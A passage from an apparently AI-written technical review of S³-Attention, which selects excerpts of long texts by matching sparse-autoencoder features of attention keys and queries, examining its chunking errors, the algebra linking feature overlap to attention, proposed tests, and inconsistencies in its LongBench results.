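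These numbers would strongly favor S³-Attention, but they are hard to reconcile with a text of 128,000 tokens, which has 32 chunks of up to 4,096 tokens. At any chunk size, the first token of the second chunk has no earlier text to attend to, and the tokens right after it have very little. If their keys still match the full pass exactly, then earlier text doesn't affect them, and they should match just as well with smaller chunks, but smaller chunks produced errors.

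The size of the errors also supports this. The first 1,024 positions of every 4,096-token chunk get the same keys as they would in a 1,024-token chunk, because the model sees the same text up to that point. If errors were spread evenly over the text, these positions alone would bring the average error to at least about 0.02 for 4,096-token chunks, and to at least about 0.039 for 2,048-token chunks, where they make up half of the positions. The reported values are lower, at 0.000 and 0.007 respectively.

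A much shorter comparison would explain this. Suppose the compared text had 2,150 tokens, and every key outside the first chunk had an error of 0.15. With chunks of 1,024, just over half of the positions lie outside the first chunk, so the average error is 0.079. With chunks of 2,048, only the last 102 positions do, and the average is 0.007. With chunks of 4,096, the whole text fits into one chunk, so chunked reading and the full pass are the same computation. Perhaps the test compared only the beginning of the long text, or a length limit cut the text off. This is an inference from the reported errors, but Ma and colleagues give the length as 128,000 tokens. The other obvious explanation is that the prototype kept the earlier keys and values after all, but then there would be no error at any chunk size.

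### How much do keys depend on earlier text?

Research on reusing KV caches is a better guide to what to expect. If many users ask about the same documents, a provider can save computation by computing each document's keys and values once and joining them as needed. But *KV Packet* (2026) explains that keys and values depend on all the preceding text, so a stored cache is strictly valid only after the same text and at the same position. Rotating a stored key can correct its position, but it cannot add the influence of text that was missing when the key was computed.

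*Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) measured the resulting difference. Keys and values from separately processed chunks differed from those of a full pass by a median relative distance of 0.34 to 0.45, and only the first chunk was identical in every layer. Some of this distance may come from the shifted positions, which would not affect the unrotated keys that S³-Attention uses. But *DARIC* (2026) corrected the positions first and still found deviations, which grew with the number of chunks and were larger in later chunks. Substantial errors are therefore likely in a text of 128,000 tokens, where 31 of 32 chunks lack their earlier context.

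Longer chunks probably help. In *DARIC*, the deviation was largest at the start of each chunk and decreased toward its end, as the tokens had more of their own chunk to attend to. But *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (2026) reports that recomputing only the beginnings of chunks leaves large deviations later in the chunks.

The missing context also affects answers. On 270 questions, *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* replaced the keys and values of the target passage with those from a full pass. The retention score rose by 0.11 when the earlier passages kept their separately computed caches, and by 0.25 when those were replaced too. This problem affects S³-Attention less because the model reads the selected excerpts from scratch, so distorted keys can only cause the method to select the wrong excerpts.

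That could still be a problem for the heads that matter most. *RedKnot* (2026) found that some key-value heads change a lot when different text precedes a chunk, while others hardly change because they attend mostly to nearby tokens. Tests on several models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, suggested that only a small share of heads change this much. These heads have long-range attention, which a model needs to find a clause thirty pages back. An average over all heads could therefore look reassuring even if chunking considerably distorts the keys of the long-range heads.

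The selected positions did not change at all, but how much this shows depends on the length of the compared text. If the text had between 2,100 and 4,096 tokens and the test used the usual settings, 40 excerpts of 129 tokens could cover all of it, and two selections that both contain the entire text must agree. If the text really had 128,000 tokens, the result would be more interesting, because the selection would have stayed the same despite errors of 0.160 in the keys. This would suggest that the ranking depends mainly on the token itself and its close neighbors, which are the same in both conditions. S³-Attention would then be robust to chunking because its features carry little of the wider context.

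With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a key can reflect 1,024 earlier tokens on average, or perhaps two pages. Most of the benchmark cannot test whether this is enough context, because the average text in its datasets fills only two to nine chunks.

*Star Attention* (2024), a method for processing long texts in separate blocks, suggests an improvement to S³-Attention. It found that each separately processed block develops an attention sink, a position near the start that receives a large share of attention, whereas a full pass has only one, at the start of the text. In S³-Attention, the opening tokens of each chunk may likewise get features that belong to the beginning of a document. *Star Attention* places the first block in front of every later block during processing, then discards the keys and values of the added copy. The sinks form in the discarded copy, and the attention pattern comes close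 to that of a full pass. For a contract, this would also let the model attend to the definitions on page 2 when it processes the clause on page 30, but it would have to process about twice as many tokens.

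## Does a shared feature mean that the model attends there?

Ma and colleagues say the goal of their scoring rule is to find the parts of a text that maximize the model's expected attention. The rule adds up the features that the question and a position share, weighted by their activation in the question and their rarity in the text, without computing an attention score. Since these features come from the same queries and keys that the model compares, the exact relation between the two scores can be derived with some algebra.

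### An attention score as a sum over feature pairs

An SAE describes a key k as the offset b, plus the direction of each active feature multiplied by its activation, plus a remainder r that it fails to reconstruct. With a shared codebook, it describes a query q in the same way, with the same offset and directions but its own remainder e:

q = b + Σ_f a_f d_f + e

k = b + Σ_g c_g d_g + r

Here d_f is the decoder direction of feature f, a_f is its activation in the query, and c_f is its activation in the key. Multiplying out the dot product gives:

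q · k = Σ_f Σ_g a_f c_g (d_f · d_g) + Σ_f a_f (d_f · b) + Σ_g c_g (d_g · b) + b · b + error

The error is e · k + (q − e) · r. Dividing everything by √d gives the attention score before rotary encoding. Kamath and colleagues apply the same kind of expansion, which they call QK attribution, to features of the residual stream.

The second sum and b · b have no effect on attention because they are the same for every key. As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out, adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The third sum differs between keys, so it does affect attention. It raises or lowers a position's score whatever features the query has, an effect that feature overlap does not capture. Kamath and colleagues found an effect of this kind in heads that generally tend to attend to names.

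With 128 active features on each side, the double sum has 16,384 pairs. Feature overlap uses only the pairs that match a feature with itself, of which there are at most 128. For each of these, the exact sum contains a_f c_f (d_f · d_f), while the overlap score contains a_f · IDF(f), which replaces the feature's strength in the key with a rarity weight.

Pairs of different features could easily matter more than the shared features. Suppose that all activations are 1 and that the decoder directions are random unit vectors in one head's 128 dimensions. A pair of different features then typically contributes only about 0.09, positive or negative. But there are over 16,000 such pairs, and their sum is typically around 11 or −11, as large as the contribution of 11 shared features. For an SAE that takes all eight key heads at once, with 1,024 dimensions, the sum is typically around 4 or −4. In a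 real SAE, features for related things often have similar decoder directions, so their contributions may add up instead of partly canceling.

### A case where overlap picks the wrong position

A small example shows that this can reverse a ranking. Take a Top-1 SAE with three features, no offset, and encoder rows equal to the decoder directions. These are the pre-activations of one query and two keys:

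| Feature | Direction | Query (3, 0) | Key A (0.5, 0) | Key B (1.6, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

The SAE keeps feature 1 for the query and for key A, and feature 2 for key B. The query therefore shares a feature only with A, so feature overlap selects A. But the dot product of the query is 1.5 with A and 4.8 with B, so after division by √2, the softmax gives B about 0.91 of the attention.

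Feature overlap gives the wrong answer because features 1 and 2 point in similar directions and B is much longer than A. The error doesn't come from poor reconstruction, since this SAE reconstructs all three vectors exactly. The full pair sum gives the correct value, which for B is 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 4.8.

Keeping more features would solve only part of the problem. With k = 2, the query and both keys would all activate features 1 and 2, so overlap would score A and B equally even though both features are much stronger in B.

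Overlap also can't count against a position. Ma and colleagues set negative pre-activations to zero, so each shared feature either raises the overlap score or leaves it unchanged. In the actual dot product of query and key, a query feature and a key feature that point in opposite directions lower the attention score. A position can therefore share several rare features with the question and still receive almost no attention because of other features in its key.

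### Heads, distance and competition

The expansion above is for one head, but S³-Attention has a single list of features for each position and layer. Suppose a layer has two heads whose queries and keys are one number each, and a feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71) across the two heads. A query of (3, 0) and a key of (0, 3) both activate this feature at about 2.1, but both attention scores are zero, because the first head multiplies 3 by 0 and the second multiplies 0 by 3. The same can happen if an SAE encodes each head separately and S³-Attention then pools the feature numbers, because a feature from one head's query can match a feature from another head's key. Ma and colleagues mention a step called head aggregation, after which each token has 128 features, but they do not describe it.

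Matching features also ignores distance, because the SAEs encode keys before the rotation. With rotary encoding, a feature that matches itself contributes a_f c_f (d_f · R^(j−i) d_f) to the attention score. If its direction lies in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, this term is negative at a distance of three tokens, so the match lowers the position's score. In the standard setting, even the slowest pair has turned halfway round after about 31,000 tokens. S³-Attention also computes the question's queries without the preceding text. Beyond layer 0, these queries can differ from the ones the model would compute at the end of the contract, so even a perfect match with them might not predict where the model would attend when reading the full text.

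For one query in one head, the softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a method can find the most attended positions without computing it. But if a method adds up scores from several heads or layers, the totals may not show which positions get the most attention. Suppose a text has 1,000 positions. In one head, every position scores 10 except B, which scores 0. In another head, B scores 8 and all the others score 0. Any other position, A, has a higher total than B, 10 compared with 8. Yet B gets far more attention, because the first head spreads its attention evenly over 999 positions, while the second gives B a weight of about 0.75.

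S³-Attention's rarity weight helps here. If one feature caused the score of 10 at 999 positions, its IDF would be 0.13, compared with 0.59 for a feature that occurs only at B, so B would rank higher. Down-weighting common features crudely imitates the softmax, in which a contribution shared by all positions cancels out. But a feature for dates might occur at 5% of the positions in a long contract, more than 5,000 in all. If the query matches dates, that feature could considerably raise the attention on all of them, yet S³-Attention excludes it.

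*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* takes competition into account by simulating a softmax over features. For each query feature, it computes the scores with all key features and converts them into shares of attention. This shows which key features a query feature favors. In a real text, however, some features occur hundreds of times and most don't occur at all, so the shares could be quite different.

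### The case for encoding queries with a key SAE

There is a better argument for the shared codebook than that queries and keys contain the same concepts. Adding one unit of feature f to a key raises its dot product with the query by d_f · q. This number is the query's sensitivity to the feature. The encoder, meanwhile, computes

w_f · (q − b)

where w_f is the encoder row of feature f (Ma and colleagues' version also adds a learned constant for each feature). If w_f is nearly the same as d_f, the result is the sensitivity d_f · q minus a number that does not depend on the query. A key SAE applied to a query then lists, approximately, the features that would raise a key's score the most. That is just what a search index needs.

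Sensitivities also take care of the pairs of different features. Expanding only the key gives:

q · k = q · b + Σ_g c_g (d_g · q) + q · r

The first term is the same for every key, so the ranking depends on the sum and on the key's reconstruction error. In the example, the query's sensitivities to the three features are 3, 2.4 and 0. Multiplying them by the keys' activations gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for A and 2 × 2.4 = 4.8 for B, which are the correct dot products. Overlap failed because Top-1 discarded the sensitivity of 2.4 and the rule does not use the keys' activations. With k = 128, S³-Attention retains more of the sensitivities, so it may do better than the example suggests. On this reading, it also matters little if a key SAE reconstructs queries badly.

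The argument would explain why tokens with different contents can share a key feature. In Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Mary" example, the query's "Mary" features and the key's "token after 'Mary'" features are different features of the residual stream, so looking for overlap between residual-stream features would not reveal the connection. But a head's matrices can map both to similar directions, so one key feature can cover both. Kamath and colleagues also found heads that attend when two things don't fit together, such as a query about red and a key about a banana. In such a head, a query about red could activate a key feature for bananas. The feature's label would then describe what the query attends to, which may be very different from what the query token means.

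All this depends on the encoder rows being close to the decoder directions, but the rows that work best for keys may be far from those directions and give wrong values for queries. Suppose keys often contain features 1 and 2 of the example together, in varying amounts. To read off both amounts exactly, the encoder needs the rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), because each gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. These rows have a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with their decoder directions. For the query (3, 0), they give 3 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, although the query's sensitivity to feature 2 is 2.4.

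Ma and colleagues do not report how similar the encoder rows and decoder directions of their SAEs are, but the SAEs' weights are enough to measure this. They could also avoid the problem without further training by computing d_f · q directly, using the decoder directions in place of the encoder.

### The same attention with different query features

The earlier example of larger keys and smaller queries was a special case of a more general limit. For any invertible matrix M, replace every query q by Mq and every key k by M⁻ᵀk, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. Then

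(Mq) · (M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ k = q · k

Every attention score stays the same. Without rotary encoding, building M into a head's query and key matrices would give a model that behaves identically on all inputs.

To see the effect on features, suppose we adapt the SAE so that every key keeps exactly the features and activations it had. If W is the original encoder matrix, the query's pre-activations change from W(q − b) to

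W(MᵀM q − b)

They are guaranteed to stay the same only if MᵀM is the identity matrix, so M must be a rotation or a reflection. Other choices of M can change which features a question activates, even though the model still attends to the same positions.

This can happen even in the simplest case, where a head's queries are multiplied by a constant and its keys are divided by the same constant, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes. Suppose feature 1 gives 3 for the query and 1 for the offset, and feature 2 gives 2 and −1. Their pre-activations are 3 − 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3, so a Top-1 SAE selects feature 2. If the queries are doubled and the keys halved, MᵀM multiplies the query by 4. The pre-activations become 12 − 1 = 11 and 8 + 1 = 9, so the SAE selects feature 1.

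*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) traces such problems to a confusion between vectors that can be added to an activation, such as decoder directions, and probes, which assign a number to an activation through a dot product. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but a change of coordinates affects them in opposite ways. A query acts as a probe on keys, but encoding it with a key SAE treats it as another key. Yao and colleagues prove that no nontrivial rule for converting probes into vectors is consistent under all changes of coordinates. Such a conversion needs a fixed measure of lengths and angles, which S³-Attention takes from whatever coordinates the trained model happens to have.

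Using decoder directions for queries would remove part of the problem, because d_f · q stays the same for every M if the SAE's directions change along with the keys. But the SAE's training would still depend on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues point out that, apart from shifts, only rotations and reflections preserve the squared reconstruction error in general. An SAE trained from scratch on transformed keys might therefore learn different features, because errors that were small could become large.

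### How much freedom rotary encoding leaves

With rotary encoding, M has to preserve the scores at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that if all pairs of dimensions turn at different speeds, M can only rotate and scale each pair separately. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the restricted set of transformations it identifies for rotary attention is complete. For a head with 128 dimensions, M then has 128 free numbers, an angle and a scale for each of the 64 pairs, instead of the 16,384 entries of an arbitrary matrix.

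Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further, because all query heads that share a key head must use the same M (*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, 2026). By that paper's count, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 8 × 128 = 1,024 free numbers. A layer with 32 separate heads and no rotary encoding would have 524,288.

The angles do not affect the shared codebook, because MᵀM is the identity for rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses such symmetries to make models easier to compress, also describes the rotations that remain between queries and keys as too few to be useful. The 64 scales per key head do affect the codebook. They can make features that point along some pairs more active in queries without changing the attention at any distance.

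One could object that S³-Attention only has to work with the one set of weights that a trained model has. Yao and colleagues accept this kind of objection. They discuss KeyDiff, a method that deletes keys from the KV cache based on the cosine similarity between keys, and do not dispute that it performs well. They argue that properties that depend on the coordinates belong to a particular set of weights. Researchers would have to show that these properties are stable across training runs before making more general claims.

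Training might also discourage very lopsided scales, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is smallest when the query and key weights for a pair of dimensions are equally large overall. Barbero and colleagues' results for Gemma 7B also suggest that the problem may be mild in practice. One could test this by rescaling the pairs, adapting the SAE so that all keys keep their features, and checking whether S³-Attention still selects the same passages. The model's own attention would be unchanged, so any difference would come from the matching method.

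### How to test the match directly

Whether feature overlap predicts attention has to be tested by experiment. Ma and colleagues report no comparison of overlap with attention weights, and they do not remove matched features to see what changes. No later work seems to do either.

The comparison would be fairly easy on texts short enough for ordinary attention. The model would read the text and the question in one pass, and the experimenter would record the attention weights from the question's tokens and from the first tokens of the answer. For each head in the four layers that have SAEs, the target would be the 40 most attended positions, leaving out the start of the text, which often attracts attention whatever the question is. Several rankings could then try to predict these positions:

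| Positions ranked by | Information used |
|---|---|
| Token identity | Whether the token also occurs in the question |
| Feature overlap | Shared feature numbers, query activations and rarity |
| Full pair sum | All feature pairs, the activations on both sides, and the offset |
| Unrotated dot product | The original vectors, including what the SAE failed to reconstruct |
| Rotated dot product | The same vectors with distance, which gives the exact order |

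The gaps between these rankings would show where information is lost. If the full pair sum did well and overlap did badly, the problem would lie in the matching rule rather than the features. If the pair sum did much worse than the unrotated dot product, the SAE would be failing to reconstruct something attention depends on. If token identity did as well as overlap, the features would add nothing beyond a search for repeated words. It would make sense to report layer 0 separately, since its unrotated keys depend only on the token.

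For a fair comparison, the overlap ranking should use the same queries as the other rankings. A second run could use queries from the question read alone, as S³-Attention does, to measure how much the missing text matters. Another useful ranking would order positions by the sum of key activations times sensitivities, Σ_g c_g (d_g · q). If the defense of the shared codebook is right, this ranking will do well even if the SAE reconstructs queries poorly.

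Even if the prediction were good, the matched features might only accompany whatever actually raises the score. The second half of the test would therefore subtract c_f d_f from the keys for each matched feature, leaving the rest of the key and all the values unchanged. Each subtraction changes a head's unrotated dot product by −c_f (d_f · q), so the experiment would only need to measure how the attention weights shift and whether the answer changes.

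The control would be to remove the same number of random features, with about the same combined length, from the same keys, because subtracting a longer vector tends to have a larger effect whatever the vector represents. In the example with keys A and B, removing the matched feature from A raises B's attention only from 0.91 to 0.97, while removing the unmatched feature 2 from B lowers B's attention to 0.26. If real keys behaved like this, removing random features could have as much effect as removing matched ones, and the matches would not explain the attention.

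Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could serve as a template. They gave it lists of items from several categories, such as fruits and animals, followed by the name of a category, and studied three heads that attend to the matching items. Using covariances between queries and keys, they identified five dimensions that encode the categories. They then swapped the components along these dimensions between the keys of an item from the requested category and an item from another category. Much of the attention moved to the other item, while swapping five random dimensions had far less effect. Some attention stayed on the original item, which suggests that the heads also match on something else. Swapping components has an advantage over removing them, because the altered keys contain only components that occur in real keys.

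The same heads provide some indirect evidence about the shared codebook. When Lee and colleagues plotted queries and keys within the category dimensions, those of the same category aligned, but the largest difference was between queries and keys. If this also holds for whole vectors, all queries are offset from the keys by a similar amount in a similar direction. An SAE trained on keys might then activate some of the same features for every question, and positions with those features would overlap more with the query whatever the question was about. The alignment by category gives some support to a shared codebook, but Lee and colleagues projected queries and keys onto separately computed dimensions, so it does not show that a single dictionary would suit both.

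In the removal experiment, the answer might stay the same even if the matched features mattered, because other heads may take over, as in the Aunt Sally example. Measuring attention as well as answers, and repeating the experiment with the attention of all other heads frozen, would help to distinguish this from a case where the features were irrelevant. With grouped-query attention, changing a stored key affects every query head that uses it. To test one head, the experimenter would have to alter the key only in that head's comparison.

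The test would also need several SAEs trained with different random seeds. If removing matched features shifted attention with one SAE but not with another, the result would be evidence about the SAE more than about the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs with 16,384 features and counted a feature as matched if another run had one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. After about 200 million training vectors, only 20% of features had a match. When the SAEs were trained repeatedly on the same 12,288 vectors, almost none did. Ma and colleagues also trained their SAEs many times on the same text, though they used far more of it.

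## Does retrieval by features find what the model needs to answer?

Ma and colleagues tested how well a model answers when it is given only the selected excerpts, rather than comparing feature overlap with attention. They used nine datasets from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs. NarrativeQA, Qasper and MultiFieldQA contain questions about a single document, such as a story or a research paper. HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require combining facts from several documents. In GovReport, QMSum and MultiNews, the task is to summarize government reports, meetings and news articles.

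The score for questions is F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "ninety days" and the model writes "ninety days written notice", half of the model's words are right and no correct words are missing, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67. The score for summaries, ROUGE-L, depends on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's summary and a reference summary. LongBench multiplies both scores by 100.

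### Averages over the nine datasets

The three models answered from five kinds of input, with the same prompts and settings throughout:

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features alone (S³-Pure) | 22.60 (22.60) | 17.50 (17.28) | 20.60 (20.60) |
| BM25 | 24.25 (24.47) | 18.80 (18.58) | 22.72 (22.72) |
| Reranked embedding retrieval | 25.04 (25.37) | 19.17 (18.95) | 23.19 (23.19) |
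| S³-Hybrid | 24.87 (24.87) | 18.80 (18.47) | 23.24 (23.46) |
| Full text | 25.01 (25.45) | 18.92 (18.70) | 23.40 (23.63) |

The first number in each cell is the published average. The number in parentheses is the average of the nine scores that Ma and colleagues list, and it differs from the published one in 10 of the 15 cases. In all ten, the sum of the nine scores differs from the sum implied by the published average by 2, 3 or 4 points, up to rounding. Random errors would be unlikely to produce whole numbers every time. Perhaps someone mistyped digits before the decimal point, or corrected them without updating the averages. Either the scores or the averages could be wrong, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

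Features alone trail BM25 by a larger gap, 1.3 to 2.1 points on every model with either set of averages. In the 27 comparisons on individual datasets, they score lower than BM25 in 22, higher in three and the same in two. BM25 finds more useful text than the features of the model's own keys and queries do, even though it only counts words and has no access to the model.

Ma and colleagues report no error bars. Most of these datasets have 200 examples in LongBench, so the difference between two methods on one question-answering dataset could plausibly have a standard error of about 2 points. The six question-answering datasets alone would then give the difference in overall average a standard error of √(6 × 2²) / 9 ≈ 0.5. The deficit of features alone is therefore probably real, but the hybrid's advantage over BM25, at most about 0.7 points on any model, could easily be chance.

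The main claim is that the hybrid loses almost nothing compared with the full text, as measured by retention, which is a method's score divided by the full-text score. For Llama, the hybrid retains 99.4% (24.87/25.01) by the published averages and 97.7% by the recomputed ones. But BM25 retains 97.0% by the published averages, and even features alone retain 90.4%. Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how much a model retains with randomly chosen excerpts or with no text, and the comparison includes neither.

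The full-text scores may also be easy to match. Ma and colleagues list results from another test environment for methods that keep only part of the KV cache. One of these, SnapKV, scores 34.82 on 2WikiMQA with Llama, whereas in their own environment Llama scores only 18.61 with the full text. They rightly warn against comparing scores across environments, because prompts and other settings affect them, but a gap this large suggests that their setup lowers the model's score substantially for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

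### What do the features add to BM25?

Ma and colleagues describe features as a complement to word matching rather than a replacement, and as particularly helpful for questions about several documents. The average over the three multi-document datasets supports this for Mistral, where the hybrid scores 23.94 and BM25 scores 21.93. With Qwen2, the two are almost equal, at 14.17 and 14.13. With Llama, the hybrid is slightly worse on average, at 27.88 compared with 28.19, and on HotpotQA it scores 47.07 compared with 48.84 for BM25.

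The best evidence that features add something to BM25 comes from NarrativeQA, which has the longest texts, at 18,409 tokens on average. The hybrid beats BM25 there on all three models. With Llama, the hybrid scores 22.28, compared with 16.81 for features alone and 17.24 for BM25. The two methods may find different relevant passages, which would explain the gain, but the hybrid also includes the beginning and end of the text, and perhaps more text overall.

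Across all 27 comparisons, the hybrid scores higher than BM25 in 11, lower in 11 and the same in five. The five ties are on GovReport and MultiNews with both Qwen2 and Mistral, and on MultiFieldQA with Mistral. The GovReport ties are hard to explain, because features alone score much lower than BM25 there (16.97 compared with 19.69 with Qwen2), so the two must select different passages. Adding the feature excerpts to the BM25 selection should then change many of the summaries, and the score would be unlikely to stay the same to two decimal places. The hybrid may have fallen back on BM25 in the tied cases, or the table may repeat some numbers by mistake. GovReport and MultiNews are also poor tests of feature matching, because they have a general instruction to summarize and no specific question.

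### Did every method get the same amount of text?

Ma and colleagues say they matched the token budgets of the retrieval methods, at roughly 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. This seems inconsistent with the hybrid, which combines the passages selected by features and by BM25 and adds the edges of the text. If features and BM25 each fill the budget with different passages, the hybrid receives twice as much text as either. It would have to drop some passages to stay within the budget, but they describe no such step and do not report how many tokens the hybrid used.

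Retrieval by features alone may also exceed the budget, since its 40 excerpts total about 5,160 tokens if they do not overlap. That is longer than the average text in Qasper, MultiFieldQA or MultiNews, so the excerpts could have covered most of the document on these datasets.

Even 2,048 tokens cover 97% of the average MultiNews input and 57% of the average Qasper paper, but only 11% of the average NarrativeQA text. A method can therefore do well on the shorter texts without being good at retrieval.

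Two further baselines would show what the features contribute to the hybrid. One combines BM25 excerpts with the edges of the text, using as many tokens as the hybrid. The other replaces the hybrid's feature excerpts with random excerpts of the same length. If the hybrid beat both on NarrativeQA, that would be good evidence that features find relevant passages that word matching misses.

### Does selection filter out noise?

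On Qasper with Llama, the hybrid scores 21.50, compared with 20.56 for the full text. Ma and colleagues suggest that the features filter out irrelevant text that would otherwise distract the model. This is plausible because many weakly matching positions can together draw most of a head's attention away from the best match.

But the Qasper result is weak evidence that the features help. Features alone score 20.04, below the full text, and reranked retrieval scores 21.43, almost the same as the hybrid. The hybrid leads the full text by 0.94 points, which on 200 questions is equivalent to fewer than two fully correct answers.

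Across all datasets and models, the hybrid beats the full text in 10 of 27 comparisons, reranked retrieval in 11 and BM25 in 7. The effect is most consistent on QMSum, where all three methods beat the full text on every model and BM25 beats the hybrid on two of the models. Leaving out text may well help on some tasks, but BM25's word matching seems to provide much of the same benefit. On HotpotQA with Llama, adding feature excerpts to the BM25 passages lowered the score by 1.77 points, so the excerpts may have distracted the model there.

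### A closer look at HotpotQA

Ma and colleagues also examined a sample of HotpotQA questions using three other measures:

| Input | Answer recall | Divergence from full-text prediction | Negative log-likelihood of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S³-Hybrid | 0.84 | 0.22 | 1.86 |
| Features alone | 0.78 | 0.65 | 2.07 |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 1.96 |
| Embedding retrieval | 0.77 | 0.38 | 1.86 |

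Answer recall is the share of questions for which the selected text contains the correct answer as a string. It is a generous measure, because a passage can contain the answer without the facts that connect it to the question. It also works badly for yes-or-no questions, which HotpotQA includes, because a simple string search would find "no" inside words such as "know".

The sample size is unknown, but all four recall values are whole percentages, which would fit 100 questions. If there were 100, features alone found just one more answer than BM25. The hybrid's higher recall is partly guaranteed, because it contains everything that either method selects, and adding any text to a selection can raise recall but never lower it.

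We can also estimate from the recall values how much the two methods overlap. If the edges of the text contributed nothing, both methods found the answer for 0.78 + 0.77 − 0.84 = 71% of the questions, only the features found it for 7%, and only BM25 found it for 6%. If the edges did contribute, the 7% would be even smaller. Two methods that succeeded independently would both find the answer for only 60% of the questions, and the features alone would find it for 18%. So the features tend to succeed where BM25 does. This could be because they respond to repeated words, or because some answers are easy to find by any method.

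The divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's predictions of the next token with the full text and with the selected text:

D = Σ_w P_full(w) · ln(P_full(w) / P_selected(w))

The sum runs over all tokens w that could come next. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives the first a probability of 90% after reading the full text. If that probability falls to 60% with the selected text, the divergence is 0.23. At 50% it is 0.37, and at 35% it is 0.66. These are close to the values for the hybrid, BM25 and features alone, respectively, so the differences between the three are substantial.

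Ma and colleagues attribute the hybrid's low divergence to selecting text by the model's own activations, which they say makes the model behave almost exactly as if it had read everything. They take BM25's divergence of 0.37 as a sign that text found by word matching surprises or confuses the model. By the same reasoning, text selected by features alone confuses it considerably more, since its divergence is 0.65. If the features picked out the text the model relies on when it reads the whole input, that text should produce predictions closer to the full-text predictions than BM25's passages do.

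Adding the feature excerpts and the edges of the text to BM25's passages lowers the divergence from 0.37 to 0.22, so the excerpts seem to contribute something. But the divergence must reach zero once the selection includes the entire text, so adding text tends to lower it whatever the method. A comparison with equal numbers of tokens matters here too.

The third measure is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Ma and colleagues call it fluency, although it measures correctness as much as fluency. Retrieval by features alone does worst on this measure too. Ma and colleagues suggest that the excerpts it selects lack local coherence, which would explain why they don't help the model predict the answer even though they often contain it.

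This explanation has some independent support. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that in SAEs that encode one token at a time, features for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions rather than over a continuous stretch of text. Smoothing the scores and cutting fixed-length excerpts may not fully make up for this. Replacing each excerpt with the whole paragraph around its peak would test the explanation. If features alone then matched BM25, the problem would lie in how S³-Attention cuts its excerpts, not in which positions it selects.

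The SAEs could also be discarding information that retrieval needs. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) tested for this in a different kind of model, an encoder trained for retrieval. It replaced the encoder's vectors with their SAE reconstructions, and searches over a standard collection of passages worked almost as well as before. Top-K features can therefore preserve much of what a search needs. But the vectors were not attention keys and queries, and the searches compared full reconstructed vectors, while S³-Attention compares lists of feature numbers.

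### The zero-shot results

Ma and colleagues describe their main experiments as few-shot, meaning that the prompt contains worked examples. In an appendix, they report a second set without such examples (zero-shot), and find that the hybrid clearly improves on the full text for Mistral, especially on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They suggest that Mistral's attention heads focus sharply but not reliably on the right places in a long text, so selecting passages in advance helps.

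This gain is doubtful. Several of Mistral's scores are identical in the few-shot and zero-shot tables, but its full-text score differs. Removing the examples from the prompt should change at least some answers under every method. If the zero-shot table reuses scores from the few-shot runs, the improvement comes from comparing a few-shot result with a zero-shot baseline.

The hypothesis about Mistral would also need evidence from its attention weights. These could show whether Mistral's heads fail to attend to the relevant passages in the full text but do attend to them in a short selection.

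### Why useful passages do not show how the model retrieves

Even if features alone had matched the full text on every dataset, this would not show that the model uses those features to decide where to attend. A passage that states the notice period is useful to a model however someone found it. BM25's passages led to better answers than the feature excerpts did, but that does not show that Llama's attention computes BM25.

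*MATCH* (2026) connects a pretrained external retriever to a model with sparse attention, in which each token can attend to only some of the earlier positions. The retriever picks additional positions that should help predict the next token, and the model can attend to them directly. The model may make good use of these positions even though its own queries and keys did not select them.

A low score doesn't rule out the mechanism either. A head may attend to a full stop whose residual stream holds information from an earlier passage. An index that tracked this head perfectly would return the text around the full stop. If that text didn't include the earlier passage, a model reading it afresh would have to answer without the information the head originally retrieved.

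The model's answer may also come partly from what it learned in training. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for some of their examples, where the selected text does not state the answer. They distinguish excerpts that contain evidence from excerpts that only provide a cue. The benchmark scores count both as successes, so they cannot distinguish retrieving the answer from prompting the model to recall it.

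### Speed and further tests

The prototype that retrieves by features can be slower than reading the full text with ordinary attention, though Ma and colleagues give no timings. They attribute this to index lists written in Python and frequent synchronization between the CPU and the GPU, whereas the full-text baseline uses highly optimized code. They expect that better code will eventually bring a speed-up in line with the reduction in tokens.

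That seems too optimistic for the first question about a text. The deepest SAE for Llama is at layer 29, so every token has to pass through 29 of the model's 32 layers before the index is complete. Reading in chunks saves some of the attention computation but none of the other computation. BM25 selects its passages without running the model. S³-Attention could make up for some of the extra computation when people ask many questions about the same document, because it can reuse the index.

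No one appears to have independently replicated these results or tested S³-Attention on a model released in 2026. The three models in the experiments date from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Newer models with a built-in indexer, such as DeepSeek-V4, would be a more informative test, because researchers could compare the excerpts chosen by features with the indexer's selection as well as score the answers.

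## Do the matched features track meaning or repeated words?

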